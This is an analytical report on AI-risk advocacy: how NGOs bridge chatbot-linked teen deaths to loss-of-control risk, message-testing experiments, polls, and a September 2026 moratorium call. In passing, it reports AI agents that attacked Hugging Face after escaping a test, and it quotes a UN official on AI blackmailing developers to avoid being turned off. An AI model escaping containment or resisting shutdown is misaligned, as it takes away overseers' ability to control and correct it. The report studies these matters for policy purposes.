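The range of endorsers is the main achievement. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists endorsers including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, a parents' group called Parents RISE!, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The conservative Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America both signed. Children, jobs and family life are much closer to the everyday work of most of these groups than loss of control is. By December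 2026, 313 organizations had endorsed the text.

Their commitment to the superintelligence clause is harder to judge. In the January version, which the Future of Life Institute published as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American federation of unions, used the same phrase in a supplementary statement. It affirmed the five headings and added eight demands about work, such as stronger bargaining rights, without mentioning superintelligence in any of them.

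Some organizations have done more than sign the declaration. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped found the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which coordinates policy work and develops campaign messages. It has more than 50 member organizations and its own chief executive. Public Citizen endorsed the declaration in March and in November joined the lawsuit to freeze development of the most advanced models. Endorsing the declaration may have influenced its decision to join the lawsuit, or it may have endorsed the declaration because it was already moving toward such action.

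Bundling many harms together can make a campaign's demands less clear. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a petition supporting the declaration, lists surveillance, addicted children, propaganda, and higher energy and healthcare bills. Readers will find something to dislike, but they may struggle to tell from it what a government should do first. Roth's test calls for a clear violation, violator and remedy, and a list this long has one recognizable group of violators but dozens of violations and remedies.

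Legislators can also enact the child protection clauses in a bundle and ignore the rest. California passed its laws on companion chatbots and frontier models as separate bills within weeks of each other, and neither bans anything like superintelligence. If a government enacted only the child protections, the unions and parents' groups would have to decide whether to keep campaigning for a superintelligence ban, which was never their reason for joining. The Future of Life Institute can fairly reply that a coalition is more likely to survive if it wins something than if it wins nothing. The institute's own poll found nearly as much support for prohibiting superintelligence until it is proven safe (69%) as for protecting children from manipulative AI (73%), so the ban may burden the coalition less than it appears to.

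### Remedies that leave the larger danger in place

Many advocates who worry about catastrophe object to present-harm campaigns because these may succeed without reducing the risk of catastrophe. For example, families obtained a settlement from Character.AI, and the company closed open-ended chats to children and eventually went bankrupt. But it was never a leading frontier developer, and its bankruptcy did not slow the companies that were.

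The best reply is that chatbot deaths and a loss-of-control catastrophe could have the same causes. If so, addressing those causes would reduce both. The lawsuits offer considerable support for this argument. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, told TIME that OpenAI did "a week of testing instead of months" because it wanted to beat Google's Gemini model. The family also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time.

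The kind of testing matters too. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the parents argue that OpenAI checked safety almost entirely with single prompts, while the danger arose in long conversations. If they are right, OpenAI's tests did not reflect how people used the model. Loss-of-control scenarios also begin with tests that miss what a model will do in real use.

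One piece of evidence serves both causes. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) cites a warning by OpenAI safety researchers that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The words come from Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's team on controlling AI systems smarter than people and resigned in May 2024. He was worried about superintelligence, but lawyers used his words in a case about an ordinary chatbot user.

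The eight states' suits are an example of bridging. The attorneys general write mainly about children, violence and bad medical advice, but Bernard and Hendrix found that they also cite the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's failure to keep a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. OpenAI made such a promise in 2023, for the team that Leike helped to lead. Iowa brings a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. A state can therefore put present harms and early signs of loss of control before one judge, accusing the same defendant of carelessness in both.

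Where present harms and frontier risks share causes, campaigners can argue for remedies that address both, such as longer tests, independent audits and liability for skipping them. But to justify a halt, they would also have to show that no amount of testing would be enough.

The second limit is that the parents explain the harm differently from people who warn of loss of control. The parents say that Adam's death was "not a glitch" but the predictable result of deliberate design choices. They say this because a company is easier to hold liable if it chose a dangerous design. In Stone's terms, they are moving the explanation from inadvertence toward intention. People who warn of loss of control say nearly the opposite, that engineers cannot reliably choose what their models will do. A campaigner who uses both explanations in the same speech invites the question of whether OpenAI designed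 this behavior or failed to prevent it. Haste is the most convincing link between the two, because a company in a hurry may choose a risky design and may also miss what its training has produced.

### Using other people's grief

Bridging can also look exploitative, especially if a campaigner is mainly concerned about extinction risk and uses a teenager's death only to get a hearing. Journalists and companies would quickly point this out, and the families might agree.

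Tech Justice Law's press release announcing Mathias Habib's case shows how far a family's views can differ from a lawyer's. His father, Charbel Habib, said that AI is "beneficial to humanity" and will help to cure cancer, but asked why a company needs to engage with children at all. Radu Lelutiu, a lawyer for two other plaintiffs, said that the new suits were further evidence that the "AI arms race must be stopped". Habib asked for something much narrower, and a campaign that put his son's photograph beside Lelutiu's demand would misrepresent him.

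Mothers Against Drunk Driving later had a similar disagreement. Its founder, Candace Lightner, left in 1985 and afterwards complained that the organization had come to oppose drinking itself. Her daughter's death had given the group its authority, but she did not support every demand it went on to make.

Campaigners can avoid most of this by asking families which demands they support and quoting them only on those. Some parents will want more than a safer chatbot. At least one parents' group, Parents RISE!, endorsed a declaration that includes both that demand and a prohibition on superintelligence. An NGO that also helps families with lawyers, publicity or counseling can better answer the charge that it is using them, because it has helped them whether or not its larger cause succeeds.

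### When the company fixes the product

Companies respond to scandals by changing their products, which can calm the public. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls, in August 2026. When the eight states sued in October, OpenAI pointed to "industry-leading age-specific protections". In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reported on a suit by Kentucky about conversations from 2025. Oberoi tried to get the same behavior from the app after the company had introduced new safety measures, but could not.

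Fixes to chatbots are a success for a campaign about chatbots, but a setback for one that uses chatbots as evidence of a larger danger, because the public may conclude that AI companies make mistakes and then correct them. Each fix makes the original death look more like the result of a flaw in an early version.

Campaigners can reply that some of the fixes have not worked. OpenAI had offered parental controls for about seven months when Mathias Habib died. His family alleges that the chatbot neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he wrote about suicide. If a court accepts this, it will be hard to attribute Adam Raine's death to a fault that OpenAI has since repaired. But a campaign that depends on this reply can succeed only while the safeguards keep failing.

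A better reply is that the fixes may work, but they came late. OpenAI added parental controls after Adam Raine had died and his parents had sued. A company can fix a chatbot after the first deaths and protect other teenagers, terrible as those deaths are for the families. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before a company corrected the model that helped to create it, and after a complete loss of control there might be no company left to correct anything. Campaigners can make this argument without claiming that a chatbot and a runaway AI system are alike. They can point out that companies acted only after people had died, and ask what would happen if companies did the same with a system whose first failure could be irreversible.

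## Experiments and surveys on present-harm and extinction messages

The case for campaigning on present harms depends on two assumptions: that a story about a chatbot and a teenager moves people more than a forecast of extinction does, and that neither subject takes attention away from the other. Researchers have tested parts of both, but almost always on the public rather than on people who run NGOs.

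### The dispute over distraction

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors replied that the letter focused on imagined future dangers and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data. *Nature*'s editors soon made a similar complaint about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their complaint and responds to it.

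Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction mean different things. Some think that people who hear about extinction will worry less about bias or lost jobs. Others are concerned about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can draw attention away from documented social and environmental harms.

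Some critics also say that talk of all-powerful AI attracts investment and so speeds up the harm. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes this and offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the growth of AI then made people worry about extinction. It also points out that companies care about immediate harms because these damage their brands.

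Some safety advocates fear that legislators may spend their limited time for AI on chatbot rules that don't cover the most capable models. Others expect concerns about AI to reinforce each other, as *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. For instance, a parent who has stopped trusting a company over its chatbot may be more likely to doubt its other assurances.

### Hoes and Gilardi's three experiments

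In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction from AI makes the public less worried about its present harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

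Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate dangers to society, a third read five about its benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that only the content would differ.

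Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. They judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 points in June. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

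| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June | +0.07 | No |
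| Impact if they happened (1–10) | May | −0.42 | No, but very close |
| Impact if they happened (1–10) | June | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven results suggests that messages about existential risk distract people from immediate harms, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

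This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms. But participants can raise all their ratings at once, while an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems. The experiments cannot show whether it has done so in newsrooms, foundations or regulators' offices.

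The article also does not settle whether headlines about immediate dangers reduce concern about extinction, as safety advocates fear. The experiment could test this because one group read only such headlines, but in the article Hoes and Gilardi report only the effects of the extinction headlines.

### Which messages make people willing to act

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages would get people to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In October 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling.

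Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Participants more often rejected the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk came last overall, but did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

This method ranks messages against one another without comparing them to no message at all, so a message that comes last might still persuade some people. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score. People also may not know what would make them act. In focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

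Two of the authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants more public pressure for AI rules, and the others work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They were looking for a message to use, and their conclusion supports the strategy they recommend.

They explain the weak result for extinction partly by saying that people avoid reminders of their own death. They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth and that nobody has experienced an AI takeover. But 21 laboratories repeated a classic experiment on the theory about death reminders and did not find the effect. The lack of experience is a more plausible explanation than fear of death, and it fits the finding that weapons of mass destruction did better.

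Extinction also came last in a British trial of 3,467 adults, run in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the lab had people read about AI harms and then scored how willing each harm made them to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

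The index probably measures every other harm against the strongest one, since the top score is exactly 100. If so, extinction's score of 14 means that it did far worse than environmental damage, not that it persuaded 14% of readers. More than a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total does not show which harm persuaded them.

Social Change Lab had earlier sought $52,750 for experiments of this kind, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Social Change Lab's funders over the previous year included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund, which paid for both general costs and specific projects.

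People may not act on the harm that frightens them most. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported another result from Social Change Lab, that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. A new data center may worry people less than such weapons, but residents can go to a planning meeting and stop it.

The forum post compares the largest protest yet by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with a petition against a single data center in Pennsylvania. About 300 people joined the protest in London in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed the petition. This is weak evidence, because signing a petition takes much less effort than marching. The London march was also not purely about extinction. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, and Transformer found that many marchers were worried about the environment or creative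 work.

The messages that did best with the public were about jobs and the environment. They mostly involve no bodily injury, so a union or an environmental group could use them more easily than a human rights group could. Messages about harm to children are the exception, since they did well in the American test and the issue also has the traits NGOs favor.

### Stories with a victim and longer arguments

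Few of these tests separate the subject of a message from the way it is told. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes an experiment that did, which Tabi Ward led as an honours thesis. She and her colleagues wrote short stories about AI risks such as harmful chatbots, deepfakes and the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, one story described an individual victim and another gave statistics. They asked 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia how concerned they were before and after reading one story.

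Every story raised concern, and those about a victim raised it significantly more. This experiment measured concern, whereas the failed replications of the identifiable victim effect measured donations, and a story about a victim may worry readers without making them more generous. The result is still useful to campaigners against catastrophic misuse, who have no real victims yet but could describe an imagined one, as long as they say that the person is imaginary.

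A longer argument can also change people's views on extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. The median estimated chance of existential catastrophe, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. People who already knew the subject well changed their minds less. But an audience that starts at 50% is very unusual, and the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk.

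### Messages after the attack on Hugging Face

The American and British rankings both came before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups that Engagious, a research firm, held with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and in August, as the public was learning about the attack. In a dial test, participants listen to a recording or speaker and turn a dial to show how they feel about each passage. In its summary, the firm does not name a client or report how many people took part.

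The script began with present problems, such as jobs and harm to children, and then moved to catastrophic risks. The July version quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support the second part. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like scaremongering to them.

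This is the most direct test of bridging so far. It suggests that bridging works only when the present harm resembles the larger danger. Concern about jobs and children got people listening, but only a story about AI agents escaping a test made loss of control believable. The results also suggest that campaigners should not rely too heavily on AI executives' admissions, at least with conservative audiences.

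The evidence is rough because there was no control group and Engagious changed other parts of the script between the rounds. For example, the August version acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some skeptics more receptive.

Participants supported all six policies in the script, including government testing, incident reporting and an emergency off-switch, whether or not they feared a catastrophe. None of these policies was a halt to development. Campaigners for milder rules may therefore not need to convince the public of the risk of catastrophe, but campaigners for a moratorium probably do.

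### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Concern about AI rose sharply in September 2026. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll in which most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity. Four days later, Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) described a further rise. The questions below come from two other polls that give more detail. Their wording follows Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which reported on a survey by the Associated Press and the research center NORC.

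| Poll | Question, as reported | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September | How concerned people are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac, September | Which concerns them more: humans using AI to do harm to humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity | 52% humans using AI, 33% autonomous agents |
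| AP-NORC, October | Whether AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, October | How important it is for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control | About 80% extremely or very important |
| AP-NORC, October | How important it is for the government to protect the country's workforce | About the same |

When Quinnipiac asked an either-or question, more respondents worried about "humans using AI to do harm" than about AI agents acting alone, which fits the idea that people look for a clear culprit. But that harm could be a deepfake or a scam as well as an engineered virus, so the 52% who chose it were probably not all thinking of catastrophic misuse.

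Americans in the AP-NORC poll rated human control of AI about as highly as protecting workers, which counts against the view that the public cares only about concrete, present harms. However, respondents could call every item important, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues made theirs choose. AP-NORC also asked about the government's priorities rather than what people fear most. Neither poll ranked extinction against job losses and harm to children.

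Concern about AI did not lead to majority support for halting its development. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing development to stopping it, although most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

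Democrats and Republicans may be growing further apart on AI risk. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If that gap grows, an NGO that tries to stay politically balanced might find the issue harder to take up.

### From survey answers to an NGO's decision

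Expressing an attitude takes much less commitment than donating or paying a membership fee. Some researchers, including Social Change Lab and Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), have come closer to measuring that commitment by counting real petition signatures, the latter in an experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in three countries. But signing a petition during a paid survey takes only a minute, and none of these tests shows that a message recruited volunteers who were still active six months later.

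Most of the experiments also measured people's reactions immediately after a single message. Researchers who return to participants days or weeks later often find that much of the effect has faded, especially if people have heard competing messages since. Campaigns repeat their messages, which may make the effect last longer, but their opponents also put out competing messages.

Survey averages can hide people whom a message drives away. One commenter on the forum post refused to join a movement solely about extinction, but would join one about harms that are already visible. A campaign that uses the extinction message may gain a few committed members but lose more possible allies.

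The biggest limitation of these surveys is that they studied the public rather than NGO officials. The officials in Carpenter's focus groups thought about their organizations' existing work and partners, which none of these surveys asked about. Public opinion still affects officials indirectly, because donors and journalists are part of the public. But even though 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival, a human rights group could still have no witness to interview about the risk and no team to assign to it.

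### An experiment on NGO adoption

The most direct test would offer NGOs a real chance to take up frontier AI and vary only how the offer describes the problem. A foundation could write to several thousand established NGOs that do not work on the subject, offering to pay half the cost of a staff member for a year. It would randomly assign each NGO a letter about a death linked to a chatbot, an AI-assisted pandemic, a loss of control over AI, or a death linked to a chatbot as a warning of loss of control. Every letter would ask the NGO to work on the same demand, such as independent testing of frontier models.

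Researchers would count the applications, then check a year after the grants ended whether the NGOs still had staff and money on the issue. They would also record what those staff worked on, because an NGO that read about a chatbot death might take up child safety and drop frontier models, which would not count as adopting the larger issue.

The experiment would have to be large. In Forster and Heinzel's trial, about 6% of organizations signed an open letter. Researchers would need roughly 1,200 NGOs for each version of the letter to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 9%. Lasting adoption is much rarer than signing. If one version led 1% of NGOs to adopt the issue and another led 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 NGOs per version to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

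There are far too few gatekeepers for such a trial. Researchers could instead show senior officials pairs of hypothetical proposals and ask which they would recommend for staff time. The proposals would vary randomly in whether they had identifiable victims, a short causal chain, a clear culprit and an existing law, and in how well they fitted the organization's current work. If 150 officials each judged eight pairs, researchers would have 1,200 choices to estimate how much each trait matters. Officials might choose differently with a real budget, so researchers would need to compare the answers with what those organizations later funded.

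## Why rights groups called for a frontier AI moratorium in September 2026

On September 29, 2026, more than 60 civil society organizations and experts called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. They described their fields as digital rights, labor rights, corporate accountability, gender justice, racial justice, education, environmental justice and civil liberties. None of these fields obviously covers the risk of human extinction, and nobody had yet died from a loss of control over AI. The dates and wording of what they and others published that month give some clues to why they acted.

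### Three weeks in September

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| September 7 | Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warns the Human Rights Council about AI |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| September 12 | Anthropic's chief executive calls for companies to "pace the frontier" |
| September 14 | Türk publishes an open letter, and the NGO Fight for the Future issues a statement |
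| September 24 | The Future of Life Institute responds to world leaders' calls at the UN to rein in the race to superintelligence |
| September 29 | More than 60 organizations and experts call for a moratorium |

Human rights groups follow Türk's office closely and cite its reports, although he has no power to give orders to governments or companies. He told the council that he shared "the concerns of industry insiders" that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, according to Reuters' *AI could pose ‘existential’ risk to humanity, UN rights chief warns* (2026). He also said he would press companies in the coming days to reduce the risks.

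Türk's speech gave the issue a clear culprit. He complained that "a handful of men" had almost unlimited power over AI and that delay helped only the big technology companies, "their owners and enablers", according to Prothom Alo's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'*. He wanted the countries that host or supply AI developers to agree on red lines, meaning limits on what AI may ever do. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI is "too powerful" if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off.

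Türk, by contrast, did not explain how AI might endanger humanity, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. A spokeswoman for his office said that failures of powerful systems could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions, and she cited July's attack on Hugging Face. Those harms would be serious, but far less severe than extinction.

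Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned the next day and warned that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). The resignation came after Türk's speech and so cannot explain it, but it gave journalists and campaigners an insider they had lacked. Coxon could testify to what people at a leading company thought they were doing, despite not having suffered an injury.

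Four days later Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026). In an open letter on September 14, Türk welcomed Amodei's proposal but called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", Global Issues reported. He asked the countries where frontier companies are based to verify what the companies' models can do and to make the companies report serious incidents and carry out human rights due diligence, but he did not ask for development to stop.

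Türk's letter also connected the danger to law that human rights groups already use. He wrote that unchecked AI development threatens the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security, and argued that AI's risks should be judged mainly by their effects on human rights. He described young adults as people who would inherit the consequences without having a say. This makes future victims seem less remote than unborn generations, because young adults already exist and can speak for themselves.

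On the same day, Fight for the Future's *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) was more hostile to the executives. The group is an American digital rights NGO that has campaigned against the use of AI for surveillance and warfare. Its director, Evan Greer, said the public couldn't trust "self-interested billionaires" but should believe them about the danger. Greer wrote that unregulated AI threatened human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself", whether people used it to kill one another or swarms of AI agents did the damage.

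Greer asked Congress for strict regulation and did not mention a moratorium. Greer also wanted rules that would not undermine open source models or entrench the largest companies. Those conditions could put Fight for the Future at odds with groups that want a halt. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, so a strict moratorium would have to stop such releases.

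By September 24, heads of government had called for pacing and coordination on frontier AI. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute that these calls were welcome but that the situation required "practical solutions". Five days later, the civil society groups called for a moratorium.

### What the signatories demanded

The full text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). Media Rights Agenda is a Nigerian press freedom group that signed. The signatories made three demands:

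- Governments should impose an immediate global moratorium on developing, financing and selling frontier models, and begin negotiating a binding treaty.
- AI companies should stop developing, deploying and selling such models, and cooperate with independent regulators.
- Investors should pause their financing, disclose how much they have invested, and press the companies they own to stop.

This goes well beyond the six-month pause in training that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023. A company that stopped deploying and selling frontier models would have to withdraw products that people use every day. The demand on governments is slightly weaker because it covers development, financing and sale but not deployment.

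A training halt would leave existing chatbots running. The wider scope helps with this weakness, because a frontier chatbot that had been withdrawn could no longer harm the teenagers who use it. But withdrawal would also cause much more disruption, since hospitals, programmers and students would lose tools they rely on. A government would be far less likely to switch off a current model than to consider delaying the next one.

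The signatories defined frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm to humans. This leaves a regulator to decide which models qualify. California's SB 53 instead defines a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it, which is a cruder measure of danger but far easier to check.

The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

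| Condition | What it would require | Harm it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight and certification | Outside assessment before release, including of containment and shutdown mechanisms | Loss of control |
| Transparency on safety | Disclosure of safety spending, serious incidents, failed tests and corrective action | Loss of control and present harms |
| Mandatory due diligence | Checks for human rights and environmental harm, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives | Mostly present harms |
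| Prohibition of dangerous capabilities | A ban on systems that people cannot reliably control, including AI that improves itself faster than they can contain it | Loss of control |
| Strict controls in critical sectors | Limits on AI in fields such as health and finance | Present harms |

The certification condition alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it applies before release and the agents escaped during a test. The ban on dangerous capabilities comes closer, since it could apply while a company is still developing a model. It is also the hardest condition to satisfy, because researchers do not yet have a reliable way to tell whether people can control a model.

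The conditions make the moratorium look temporary, which is easier to defend than a permanent ban. But all five would have to be met at once, in every country with frontier developers, and someone would have to decide when that had happened. Opponents can fairly say that such a halt might last for decades. Supporters can reply that companies would finally have a strong reason to accept regulation, because they could not sell anything until it was in place.

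### The statement measured against the four traits

The signatories chose surprisingly weak examples of bodily harm. They wrote that "the harms are already here" but turned next to experts' warnings of an existential threat, which is a future harm. They then listed harms that AI was already causing or worsening: mass fraud, surveillance, weapons systems, misinformation, the loss of entry-level jobs, and the concentration of power and wealth. Only the weapons clearly involve bodily injury. In this list they named no victim and left out the teenagers whose parents have sued chatbot companies, although those cases show all four traits at their strongest.

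This is likely because the list reflects the signatories' own work. Labor groups document job losses and digital rights groups document surveillance, so each could cite evidence it had already collected. The signatories wrote that they had "consistently documented these harms". Lawyers and parents' groups have led the work on chatbot suicides, and children's organizations had their own statement. In July, a coalition of more than 50 organizations and experts, including Save the Children, asked governments for ten measures to protect children, according to Save the Children's *Global coalition tells governments to make AI safe for children* (2026). Save the Children, a large NGO with an obviously vulnerable group to defend, had joined a coalition about as large as the one calling for a moratorium, but asked for something much narrower.

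The list also omits catastrophic misuse. An AI-assisted pandemic should have been easier for rights groups to invoke than loss of control, because it has a shorter causal chain and a firmer basis in law. But the signatories did not name disarmament or health among their fields, a gap between sectors that Carpenter's research on neglected issues would predict. The Elders, a group of former leaders that Nelson Mandela founded, did warn of catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks in a declaration on AI, alongside surveillance, discrimination and the electricity that data centers consume.

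**Causal chain.** The signatories relied on a simple claim, that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than the safeguards needed to control them. A layperson can follow this claim, and the break-ins support it. People with very different fears could also sign on to it, because "safeguards" could mean protection against fraud or against a runaway model. The signatories attributed the claim of an existential threat to experts and did not try to explain how a lack of safeguards might lead to extinction.

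The signatories blamed companies for racing ahead after each warning and fighting binding rules, and governments for still discussing regulation instead of passing it. They did not single out any company in these passages. Accusing the whole industry suits a demand for one rule that binds everyone, and it counters the excuse that a rival would take the lead. But it shames companies less effectively than accusing OpenAI over a particular test would.

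The signatories argued that AI rules fall far short of those for medicines, aviation and "controversial weapons", an investors' term for arms such as landmines and cluster munitions. Many funds already refuse to invest in companies that make such weapons, so the demand on investors adapts a method that disarmament campaigners have used for years. The signatories did not accuse anyone of breaking a specific law, but they asked governments to make human rights due diligence mandatory, which would turn a standard their lawyers already know into an enforceable duty.

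Existential risk takes up one sentence in the statement's list of harms, but it influences the remedy more than the other harms do. Fraudsters and surveillance companies can do a great deal of damage with cheap or older models, which a frontier moratorium would not restrict. None of the five conditions for lifting the moratorium is mainly about jobs, so governments could meet them all and lift it while companies kept replacing young workers. Only the fear that people will lose control of the most advanced models can justify stopping their development everywhere, though the more familiar harms help the statement attract allies.

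### Who signed, and where Amnesty and Human Rights Watch stand

The 60+ figure in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, from the Business and Human Rights Centre, an NGO that tracks companies' effects on human rights, includes individual experts, so fewer than 60 organizations may have signed. Media Rights Agenda presented the call as a joint one with other members of IFEX, an international network of free expression groups, and with national, regional and international organizations.

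By comparison, 483 organizations signed the open letter about the International Monetary Fund in Forster and Heinzel's experiment, and 313 had endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration by December. The September call therefore started with a modest number of signatories. The totals are not a fair measure of sympathy for a moratorium, though, because the experimenters emailed thousands of groups and the declaration had been open for months.

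Signatures from Amnesty International or Human Rights Watch would matter more than the total number of signatories, since both are gatekeepers, but it is unclear whether either signed. Media Rights Agenda's announcement names IFEX first rather than a more famous ally. This may mean that Amnesty and Human Rights Watch were not leading the effort, although Media Rights Agenda is an IFEX member and would naturally mention its own network first. Neither Amnesty nor Human Rights Watch appears to have issued a separate call for a frontier AI moratorium.

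Both have demanded bans on AI before, so they do not oppose banning a technology in principle. In June 2021 they helped draft an open letter calling for a global ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that enable mass surveillance. Human Rights Watch has also campaigned for years against autonomous weapons. Those demands target particular uses of AI against people who are being watched or might be shot, whereas a frontier moratorium targets a model because of what it may become able to do.

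The evidence so far suggests that smaller, more specialized groups moved first. The same happened with cluster munitions, where Human Rights Watch joined a call for a ban that others had already made. The gatekeepers' silence in the autumn of 2026 is therefore a poor predictor of what they will do in a few years.

### The June statement on AI in warfare

The September signatories linked to an earlier joint statement on AI in warfare, dated June 17, 2026, as proof that they had raised the alarm about the "reckless pace" of AI development. Access Now, an international digital rights NGO, published the earlier statement, as did the Association for Progressive Communications, under the title *Joint statement; AI-accelerated warfare must stop*. The June and September statements differ a great deal.

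| | June: AI in warfare | September: frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Killing in war at greater speed and scale | An existential threat, plus fraud, surveillance, job loss and other present harms |
| Culprit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, by name, and the armies they supply | AI companies, their investors, and governments that fail to regulate |
| Law | The laws of war, human rights law and international criminal law | Due diligence that governments should make mandatory, and comparisons with other dangerous industries |
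| Demand | Stop supplying AI for use in choosing and attacking targets | Stop developing, deploying and selling frontier models |

The June statement fits the traits far better. It cited an NBC investigation which found that Anthropic's Claude and a targeting platform called Maven were playing a role in American and Israeli attacks on Iran. The case involved people under bombardment, companies with military contracts, and laws that already protect civilians. The statement's concern about "pace" was mainly about how fast armies could select and hit targets. By September, signatories were citing the same work as a warning about how fast companies develop AI in general.

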